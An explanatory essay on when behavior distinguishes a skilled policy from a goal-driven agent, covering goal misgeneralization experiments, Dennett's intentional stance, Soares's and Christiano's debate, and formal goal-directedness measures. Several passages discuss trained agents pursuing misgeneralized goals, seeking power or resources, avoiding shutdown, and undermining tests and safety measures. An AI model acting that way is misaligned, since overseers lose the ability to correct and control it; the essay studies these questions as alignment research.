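# Skill or Want: When Behavior Can Tell a Competent Policy from a Goal-Driven Agent

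## One policy, two descriptions

Observers can describe a system that reliably brings about some outcome as skilled at bringing it about or as wanting it. Two people might earn the same large amount this month, one because she is good at earning and the other because he wants money. Their behavior may look alike until their rent is paid, when she stops and he continues. The same two descriptions can be applied to animals that gather food and to trained AI systems that gather resources across many tasks. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about when the descriptions predict different behavior, and about whether there is any remaining dispute when they don't.

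Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn its observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) write it as π(d | c), the probability of decision d given the inputs c. This notation doesn't specify how the system gets from input to decision, so several accounts of the system can fit the same policy.

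A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or step. Designers use one to train a policy by making actions that earned high numbers more likely. Observers also use one to describe what a trained policy seems to pursue, and the function that best describes the policy may differ from the one used to train it. The *training distribution* is the set of situations that training draws on and how often each occurs.

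### The token agent

Suppose designers train an agent on three tasks: building a bridge, crossing a river, and outbidding a rival at an auction. Each episode starts in a walled yard with tokens in plain view and a sign showing the task. Tokens buy planks, ferry rides and higher bids. The reward function gives one point for completing the task, subtracts a small amount for every step, and gives nothing for collecting tokens. The agent could manage without tokens, but each one helps it finish faster or more reliably, and no yard holds more tokens than the task can use. After enough episodes, the agent collects all the tokens every time before starting the task.

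A *skill* is competence at bringing about outcomes, and it can serve different ends. On the skill account, the agent gathers tokens because the current task needs them. A *standing want* is a disposition to bring about a certain outcome across tasks, whether or not the current task calls for it. On the want account, the agent values tokens in every task, in addition to finishing the task. A *habit* is a response triggered by a cue, regardless of the current value of its result. On the habit account, the agent picks tokens up on sight. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan's survey of brain research, in which they describe habits as automatic, computationally light and inflexible, and goal-directed control as slow, computationally demanding and adaptable.

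An agent that wants tokens and gets them must also be good at getting them, so the choice is between explaining its behavior by skill alone or by skill together with a want. Wants can also exist with little skill, since a poor chess player may want to win as much as a good one.

Simple arithmetic shows why the accounts agree in training. Let k be the reward points the agent loses by picking up one token. Let b be how much that token raises the agent's expected score on the current task, before subtracting k. Let w be the extra value a token has for an agent with a standing want.

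- Skill: pick up the token if b > k.
- Standing want: pick up the token if b + w > k.
- Habit: pick up the token if it is in view.

The designers built the yards so that every token is in view and b exceeds k for all of them. Since w is positive, b + w exceeds k as well. All the rules therefore give the same answer at every token in every yard. (The want here is for getting tokens. A want to keep them would show already in training, as reluctance to pay the ferryman.)

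The rules can differ in a task that the designers never used, such as carrying a message, where tokens are worthless and b is zero. The skill rule leaves the tokens on the ground, the habit rule picks them up, and the want rule picks them up if w is larger than k. A weaker want would show only in tasks where a token is almost worth fetching. Telling a want from a habit takes other changes, such as hiding the tokens or blocking the usual way to them.

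Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a similar small simulated world. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point when a monster ran into it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so an agent that always preferred shields would score about as well as one that preferred them only while monsters were present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered situations without monsters, did not do this.

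Two details of the experiment also apply to the tokens. First, training contained the information needed to separate the preferences, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but a policy that overvalued shields persisted because it still scored well. Second, in the long episodes the agent collected more shields than an agent trained on 200 steps did, but fewer than a constant preference would produce, so a trained system need not fit any of the accounts neatly.

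### Three senses of "the same behavior"

"The same behavior" may mean only the behavior somebody has observed. The skill, want and habit accounts may fit a record of a thousand episodes equally well and still differ on the next one. Suppose, contrary to the stipulation above, that in one yard out of ten thousand a token lies so far away that fetching it is a net loss. The skill and want accounts can differ on that yard, and the record may well not include it. If the policy is probabilistic, the record is even weaker evidence, because it shows which actions were taken but only roughly how likely each was. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, estimated the policy of a language model moving through small grids by counting how often it took each action over repeated runs.

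A stronger claim is that the accounts agree across the whole training distribution, including yards that training could have produced but didn't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if the intended goal and a substitute for it require the same behavior, and distinguishing if they don't. Every yard in the token example is non-distinguishing.

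Engineers usually check a system against held-out data, which comes from the training distribution but wasn't used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that this check is a poor guide to how a system behaves under other conditions. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's random starting point. Models that did equally well on held-out data diverged on tests of other conditions. These models matched only in average score, so some may already have differed on individual inputs in training. The token accounts, by contrast, agree at every token but still differ on the message task.

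A system's behavior outside training also depends on what it believes, and Bellot and colleagues give an example in which the goal stays fixed. A medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximize an outcome that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned exactly what each treatment does among the patients in its training environment, but two different models of how blood pressure works fit every frequency in those data. Then a second drug holds everyone's blood pressure at one value. The expected outcome is now 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 under one model, but 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. We cannot tell from the training data which model the AI uses, so we cannot tell what it will prescribe. This makes it harder to infer what a system wants from its behavior in new situations. If the token agent collects tokens on the message task, it may want them, or it may believe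 that messages need tokens as postage.

For AI, the difference between a skill and a want matters in practice because it may show only in situations the system wasn't trained on. A system that is only skilled at acquiring money, computing power or access may not use that skill when a task doesn't call for it, whereas a system that wants these things would still pursue them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Whether trained systems have such motives is a separate question. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) concludes that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but this conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the agent learns a goal during training. *A Review of the Evidence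 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) held that nobody could yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal.

The strongest claim is that two systems agree on every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever present. Such systems have the same policy, and no experiment that only supplies inputs and observes outputs can tell them apart. Only then could the choice between "skill" and "want" be merely a choice of words. If the agreement is any weaker, the two descriptions may imply different behavior in some situation, and that is a difference of fact even if the situation never arises.

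Some researchers doubt that even full agreement settles the matter. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small neural networks that each compute a single picture by turning a pixel's position into its color. One image therefore shows such a network's output for every input, which is impossible for a large language model. Two of the networks draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images together over many generations, and the other from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its error. The Picbreeder network is orderly enough inside that changing one particular connection smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changes to single connections in the other network tend to distort the picture incoherently.

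Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that such hidden differences can emerge after further training, even between networks that initially match on every input. They took networks that produced the same picture or curve and repeatedly trained them to change one part of it and then restore it. The orderly networks preserved the untrained part substantially better, as long as the changes suited the way they were organized.

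Two token-gathering agents might share a policy on every input but respond differently to further training on the bridge task, changed so that tokens are no longer worth fetching. One might stop gathering tokens everywhere, while the other stops only at bridges. Someone who thinks of a want as an inner structure could take this as the real difference between the agents. Those who see a want as a pattern in behavior could answer that a response to retraining is more behavior, and that a full list of possible inputs should have included the retraining. The picture networks don't settle this disagreement, because they have no goals to speak of. They show only that systems with the same policy can differ internally in ways that later matter.

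### Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute

Two people who agree on this much but still disagree about whether an agent "wants" tokens may be disagreeing about a word. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives a method for checking, starting from a story by William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once the bystanders separate the two meanings, they have nothing further to find out.

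Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word, preferably along with its agreed synonyms, and look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough check that it is part of that dispute, reasonable parties who came to agree on whether the sentence is true should then also agree on the original claim. The dispute is verbal if they find no such sentence, and substantive if they find one and their disagreement over it is not itself about words.

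For the token agent, the ban covers "wants", "desires" and "values". Without these words, one observer may still predict that the agent will pick up tokens on the message task, and the other that it will leave them. They then disagree about the world, and a trial can settle the question. But suppose the observers agree about what the agent would do on every task anyone can describe, about its inner workings, and about how it would respond to retraining. Then they disagree only about the word, and Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right thing to do in a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

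In disputes about what something is, Chalmers replaces the contested word with numbered ones. Here, want-1 could be the disposition to pick up tokens in every task, whether or not they are useful, and want-2 an inner state that represents tokens as worth getting and steers the agent's plans. An agent that picks up tokens out of habit could have want-1 without want-2. Observers who argued about whether the agent wants tokens may find that they agree about both, or that they disagree only about want-2 and so know what to investigate.

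The test's result depends on who is disagreeing and what they already agree on, so whether a dispute over "the agent wants tokens" is verbal or factual can vary from one pair of observers to another. The test also fails when a word expresses a concept so basic that no other words can describe its subject, because banning the word would then prevent people from stating a real disagreement. Chalmers thinks such words are rare in English, but a philosopher who counted "want" among them would not accept the test's result.

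His advice for contested notions such as belief is to ask what we need them for and which states can meet that need, rather than what they really are. One obvious use for the notion of a want is to predict what an agent will do next. Daniel Dennett calls treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires "taking the intentional stance". On his view, if people can predict a system well this way, that is enough for it to count as wanting something.

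## The view that wanting is a pattern in behavior

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argues that any system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably and extensively predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and he applies the same test to desires. On this view, if the best way to predict the token agent is to treat it as wanting tokens, there is no further question of whether it really wants them.

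### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two others. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores those details and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, though the prediction may fail if somebody fills it with liquid helium.

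To use the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to the system the true beliefs that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. People's basic desires include survival, food and comfort. Other desires derive from these, because a rational agent also wants whatever it believes to be the best means to its ends.

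Under this last rule, even the skill account uses the intentional stance and attributes wants to the token agent. The skilled agent wants to finish its task quickly, and it wants tokens as long as it believes they help. The want account adds a desire for tokens that doesn't depend on that belief.

A chess computer shows how useful the stance can be. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a player can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would later lead to losing a rook. The stance seldom picks out a single move, but it reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

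### Why the pattern is real although the stance is a choice

Dennett requires a description in terms of beliefs and desires to add predictive power. If successful prediction were enough, almost anything might seem to qualify. An observer could describe the lectern in Dennett's lecture room as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett rejects the description because everyone already knew that, and the observer chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

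Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They could predict a stockbroker without attributing beliefs and desires to him, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat, so perhaps people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. They could calculate the exact finger movements and sounds with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

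In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes this more precise with a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing the color of each dot in turn takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anybody can come up with it. A real pattern can therefore have exceptions, and people can still profit by betting on it if they allow for some errors.

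He extends the idea to behavior with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one fixed rule about how many of their neighbors are on. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule cell by cell. But a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could usually predict what the grid would do next by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. The rule fixes everything that happens, so the desire to win is a pattern in what the cells do and adds nothing to the grid's physics.

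Dennett holds that such patterns play a causal role. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. Whether passersby can understand the sign predicts crowd size better than the color of its lettering does.

Dennett's simplest case is the thermostat. One can say that it wants the room warmer and believes that the boiler is off, but an engineer could attach the same control unit to other equipment and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Only its present connections tie its "desire" to temperature. Dennett imagines giving it a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to a different job without reorganizing it, and fewer interpretations of it fit.

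Dennett's criterion therefore constrains a system's insides, because only a complex system could behave so flexibly. (Critics object that a vast table of stored responses could behave in the same way.) But he doesn't require a separate inner part for each belief or desire. He expects something loosely like that to be true of the brain, but he treats it as a further empirical claim. If it turned out to be false, the pattern in behavior would still be real.

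### Soares's argument from difficult tasks

Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect this kind of pattern in capable AI systems. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he was answering people who saw little sign of desire in language models and thought that those who had predicted goal-driven AI should change their minds. His argument has five steps:

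1. A long task, such as a novel engineering project, requires a system to bring about a particular outcome in a large world that it can't fully observe.
2. Such a world keeps producing obstacles that the original plan didn't anticipate.
3. A system that switched targets at each obstacle wouldn't reliably reach the one it started with. To succeed, it probably has to find a way around each obstacle and return to the same target.
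4. This observable persistence is what Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles.
5. As AI systems get better at long tasks, they will therefore want things more, in this sense.

A chess program that wins however its opponent plays reliably steers the board toward checkmate, as though checkmate were its internal goal. By contrast, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals. Soares, who credits the example to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes no claim about the mechanism inside such a system.

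Soares says that his point seems almost tautological, and the conclusion follows quickly once the fourth step defines wanting as persistence. The substantive claim is the third step, about what a system needs in order to succeed. A group of people could complete a long project with an AI that handled only short pieces of it, if the people decided how to respond to each surprise. The group as a whole would then be persistent, but the AI might not be very persistent itself. A reader who later reviewed the essay suggested keeping people in the loop for this reason, and also argued that an AI could want to complete a long task and want even more strongly to act with integrity. Such an AI would fit Soares's definition, but its possibility weakens any inference from persistence to danger.

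Soares's second claim is that a system's target need not be the one its designers trained it to pursue. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. At the time, these wants also served their genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of their genes), so aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to maximize it. The difference became obvious when people invented birth control. Soares expects AI systems to acquire a similar mix of targets that correlated with success in training, though he admits he offers little argument for this. The agent that learned to overvalue shields in the experiment by Shah and colleagues is a small example of such a mismatch.

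Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a chapter called "Learning to Want" in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critical blog post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1*, reports that they describe even mapping software as wanting to reach the destination the user enters. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports a more cautious version of their view, in which AI has no wants of its own but people can reason about it as though it did. The two reports are compatible if the book uses "want" in Soares's behaviorist sense. Dennett would say that any system this reasoning predicts well enough does have wants. The book also returns to the second claim. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it compares AI training to human evolution.

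### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a comparison of probabilities. They describe a system as a *device* when they map its inputs directly to outputs, and as an *agent* when they explain its outputs by a goal. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely should, after watching the system, assign the agent description this probability:

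P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the system's actions, given what it observed, averaged over all the agent descriptions that the observer considers. M_device is the same average for the device descriptions. To allow for imperfect agents, each agent description assigns probability 1 − ε to taking one of the best actions for the agent's goal and ε to taking some other action. M_agent also averages over different values of ε.

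Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because a system without that goal would be unlikely to get there. The device description was far more probable when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. They didn't test whether the triangle that turned at walls could be better described as wanting to avoid them, because their list of goals included only the balloons.

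An agent in this sense doesn't have to plan. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, included a neural network that could play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of what it does. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple. The token agent in its training yards is closer to the thermostat, because "pick up any token in view" is about as short as "it wants tokens" and predicts the same actions. Comparing the descriptions therefore gives little reason to say the agent has a want rather than a habit until someone changes the yards.

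The result also depends on how much weight the observer gives to simplicity. One method halves a description's weight for every extra bit of length. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices also lose weight for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, and they suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective. Dennett's claim that success is objective can still hold, but only after the observer has chosen which descriptions to compare and how to weight them.

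### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a particular goal by how well it predicts a policy. They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single decision d in situation s, the goal predicts each action with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

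where E[U | d, s] is the expected value of U after that decision and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β represents how competently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows the prediction concentrates on the best action. This formula assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does by U. The score of a policy π is then

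MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that the policy produces. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.) For a series of decisions, the score adds up these differences, and the predictions take later decisions into account.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because reversing the goal predicts its behavior perfectly.

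The score also depends on how hard a goal is to reach. In another test, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four. The optimal policies then scored lower for the goal of reaching the target, because more policies would have done well by accident. By the same reasoning, an agent that gathers tokens in a world where it could hardly avoid them gives little evidence that it wants them.

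To apply the score to the token agent, suppose it makes one decision per episode, to pick up a token or leave it. Having the token raises the expected task score by b = 0.2, and fetching it lowers the task score by k = 0.1. Picking it up on a training task therefore gains 0.1 points, so the goal of scoring task points predicts "pick up" with a probability that approaches 1 as β grows. The logarithm of that probability approaches 0, so the score approaches 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The goal of having tokens makes the same prediction and earns the same score.

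The example now includes message tasks, where a token is worthless and fetching it loses 0.1 points. One agent picks up every token, and another leaves tokens behind on message tasks. The table gives their scores for each goal.

| Share of message tasks | Always picks up: token goal | Always picks up: task-point goal | Leaves useless tokens: token goal | Leaves useless tokens: task-point goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
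| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

When half the tasks are messages, the task-point goal favors the wrong action half the time for the agent that always picks up, so no value of β does better than a random guess. When messages are rare, the same goal predicts 99 percent of the agent's decisions and scores almost as well as the token goal.

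MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result about such ties. An agent that pursues a final outcome may want a means to it in some circumstances and not in others, so it need not score highly for the means. But if every connection between its decisions and the outcome runs through the means, it scores at least as high for the means as for the outcome. They say that control of the means is then indistinguishable from a final goal. Message tasks break the tie because the sign in the yard now determines whether tokens are useful.

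The paper acknowledges that its score covers only the range of situations in which it is measured, and that the score depends heavily on which outcomes are considered. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes the earlier paper's definition as part of an argument that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### When every policy fits some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what an observer can conclude from fit alone. They assume the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imagined environment, containing a signal for success, in which those responses would give the system the best chance of succeeding at least once. This environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants.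 It need not resemble the system's real one.

Under these rules, every system fits some description of this kind, although the description may be trivial. If a system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same history, there is even an environment in which its policy is the only optimal one. In one such environment, success becomes impossible as soon as the system departs from its policy. The token agent, for example, could be described as believing that it will fail forever if it deviates from its exact routine.

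Such an attribution can also stay consistent over time. If a description fits the system now, an updated version will fit after the next observation, provided the system updates its supposed beliefs as though it hadn't succeeded yet. Updating this way is reasonable for a system that needs to succeed only once, since its next action matters only if it hasn't already succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to attempts to recognize agents by their behavior, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. It rules out the simple test of asking whether any goal and beliefs fit the behavior, but it doesn't rule out comparing how concise the descriptions are. Saying that the token agent wants to do exactly what it does, and counts anything else as failure, takes as many words as listing its behavior, and has the same fault as the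 lectern's desire to stay put. Orseau and colleagues can penalize such a goal for its length, and MacDermott and colleagues can exclude it by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcomes they consider. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet determine which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory or other resources.

### Which further behavior counts

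"It wants tokens" and "it wants to finish its task" are both short descriptions, and both predict every decision in training, so we can't choose between skill and want by picking the simpler description. Someone who thinks wanting is a pattern in behavior therefore has to say which behavior beyond training belongs to the pattern.

The pattern has to include what a system would do in other circumstances, not only what it has done so far, and both Soares and Dennett treat it that way. Soares's aliens could predict early humans well by treating them as pursuing genetic fitness, but he counts the aliens as mistaken because of what people did after inventing birth control. Dennett's reply about the Martians also depends on what would have happened if the broker had moved differently.

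Soares's definition requires many starting points and obstacles, but these don't necessarily distinguish between the accounts. If someone hides the tokens in a bridge-building yard, an agent that wants to finish the bridge may search for them just as hard as one with a standing want for tokens. Likewise, a chess program can pursue checkmate against every defense without trying to start a game. Soares's argument gives a reason to expect wants that last as long as a task does, but it doesn't show that they continue when the task changes. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, questioned the step from the first claim to the second in his reply to Soares.

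Message tasks distinguish the accounts, but as the table shows, the scores depend on how common those tasks are, and the agent's behavior doesn't determine the right proportion. An engineer could use the mix of tasks the agent will meet in deployment. An error on a rare task might then hardly affect the score, but if it could be disastrous, she would have reason to examine that task separately.

Dennett accepts that more than one description may fit the same behavior. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each predicts her well overall and treats his failures as noise, but they fail on different occasions, and neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve his account. Brown may even predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Dennett denies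 that this must make Brown's interpretation better, since Jones may have predicted better on other occasions. There could then be two equally real patterns and no deeper fact about which of them gives Ella's true desires. An agent that picks up some useless tokens and leaves others could be in the same position. One observer could describe it as wanting tokens but sometimes missing them, and another as wanting to finish its tasks but sometimes wasting time.

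## The view that a skill can be redirected and a want cannot

Some researchers agree that wants show in behavior, but they look for them in how a system responds when its task changes. They expect a system that only has a skill to use it for whatever people ask next, and a system with a want to keep pursuing its old target. The sign in the token agent's yard works like an instruction, so the message task was already a small test of this kind.

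### Christiano's reply to Soares

Paul Christiano took this view in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, in which Soares had argued that long tasks require a system to keep returning to one target, and that doing so is wanting. Christiano described a system that is good at identifying the action with the highest expected X. He thought this left it unclear whether the system wants X in the sense that matters to arguments about AI risk. He proposed asking the system which action would maximize Y. If it answers just as well, he argued, it has procedures for working out the consequences of actions, and its success with X was not evidence that it wants X.

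The earlier rule for picking up tokens can express this. If b_s is how much a token raises the expected score on the task that sign s sets, and k and w are the cost and the extra value from before, the agent picks up the token if

b_s + w > k

A new sign changes b_s but not w, which is zero in an agent that is only skilled and positive in an agent with a standing want.

Doing badly at Y isn't enough to show that a system wants X. A chess program can't play Go, but that doesn't mean it would rather play chess. A system might also keep doing X out of habit after its task changes. Better evidence would come from a system that can pursue Y but uses its abilities to get X instead. It therefore helps to know how much of its ability a system leaves unused, which Everitt and colleagues have since tried to measure in language models.

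Another commenter defended Soares by quoting one of his earlier comments. Nobody can fully plan a series of biology experiments in advance, because the choice of each experiment depends on earlier results, and a plan covering every possible result would be too big to write down. Similarly, a chess program can't list all the moves it will need before the game starts. Something has to keep reasoning as the results come in, and Soares thought people would then have to worry about what this reasoner is aiming at.

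Commenters on Christiano's side answered that people could ask the system for the next good action after each surprise. One imagined training an AI to work toward an objective six months away, with a person rating how useful each hour of its work seemed for that objective. Such an AI seems more likely to want to take actions the rater will approve of than to want the distant objective. The same commenter thought corporations often reach distant goals in a similar way. Someone replied that corporations are full of wants, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but an employee who wants to please her boss this week needn't care what the company achieves in ten years.

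Christiano thinks that a system which earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to have a standing want, either for reward or for something that consistently went along with reward in training. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence rather than with ability at long tasks in particular, and he thinks every new language model provides some evidence about it.

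### Banning the word "want"

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, defended Soares's use of the word "want". He held that the language models of 2023 did want things when people gave them suitable prompts and software that let them act on their own, and that wanting comes in degrees. Christiano objected that anyone can control this kind of want by writing a different prompt. Arguments about AI risk, he wrote, rely on "your inability to control what the AI wants, and your inability to test it".

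He accused Soares's side of a sleight of hand, changing the meaning of "want" halfway through the argument. The first step is that if an AI completes a long task, the whole system wanted to complete it, by definition. The second is that an AI that wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures. Each step may sound reasonable, but a system that takes its target from a prompt makes the first true without supporting the second.

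Kokotajlo agreed that the arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to notice and control what an AI wants. But he didn't think the definition of a want should include this inability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had argued alongside Christiano that an AI might complete long projects while people chose and changed its targets. Kokotajlo told him that an AI that wants whatever its prompt specifies would be very safe and would still want things.

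Chalmers's test can separate the verbal part of this exchange from any substantive part. Without the word "want", Christiano and Kokotajlo can both say that a language model with a target in its prompt will propose ways to reach it and adjust to obstacles. Christiano wrote that nobody disputed this. They can also both say that the models of 2023 didn't seem to carry preferences of their own from one prompt to another, and Kokotajlo explicitly accepted that too. They agree about how those models behaved, so their disagreement over whether the models "wanted" things was verbal.

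Other disagreements remain after the ban because they don't depend on the meaning of a word. One is whether systems that get better at long tasks will also become more likely to pursue one particular target whatever their prompts say. Soares's argument implies that they will, while Christiano saw no compelling reason to think so and wanted his opponents to turn the idea into predictions. Greenblatt thought it at least plausible that people would keep setting the targets of long-running agents through prompts and software they understood. He also said that this could fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, and another commenter answered that people would be strongly tempted to train agents that way. Researchers could give one trained system many unrelated tasks and check whether some outcome, such as the system acquiring money or access, happens more often than the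 tasks explain.

People found it hard to agree on such a prediction. One commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookstore. If an AI could do this, he gave an 85 percent chance that one "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could too. A critic replied that almost the whole disagreement was about how to measure "tool-like."

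Another participant suggested that a system is like a tool to the extent that it has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it. A calculator has none, even if somebody builds it into a machine that has some. A prompt can likewise turn a tool-like language model into part of a system with a goal. Whether "the AI" keeps its target across prompts therefore depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the AI. If the prompt is separate, a new one redirects the same system, but if it is included, a new one creates a different system with its own fixed target.

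### Changing how actions work

Christiano's test changes the instruction, while *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) changes the effects of a system's actions and counts the system as an agent if it would then choose a different policy. A firm that knew its customers had become more sensitive to price would set a different price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, even though it stops water as well as something made for the purpose. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

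Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it chose only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. When an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

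The mouse therefore adapts to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but it may value only one of the outcomes they affect, its position or getting the cheese, for its own sake. To tell ends from means, the experimenter cuts the links between each outcome and its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It still responds to changes in the cheese's location when getting the cheese has no further effects, so Kenton and colleagues classify getting cheese as an end.

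For the token agent, the experimenter would make tokens useless, make sure the agent knew this, and then change what it takes to collect them, perhaps by putting them behind a wall with a gate. An agent that wants tokens would learn to use the gate, while one that gathered them only for its bridge would have no reason to.

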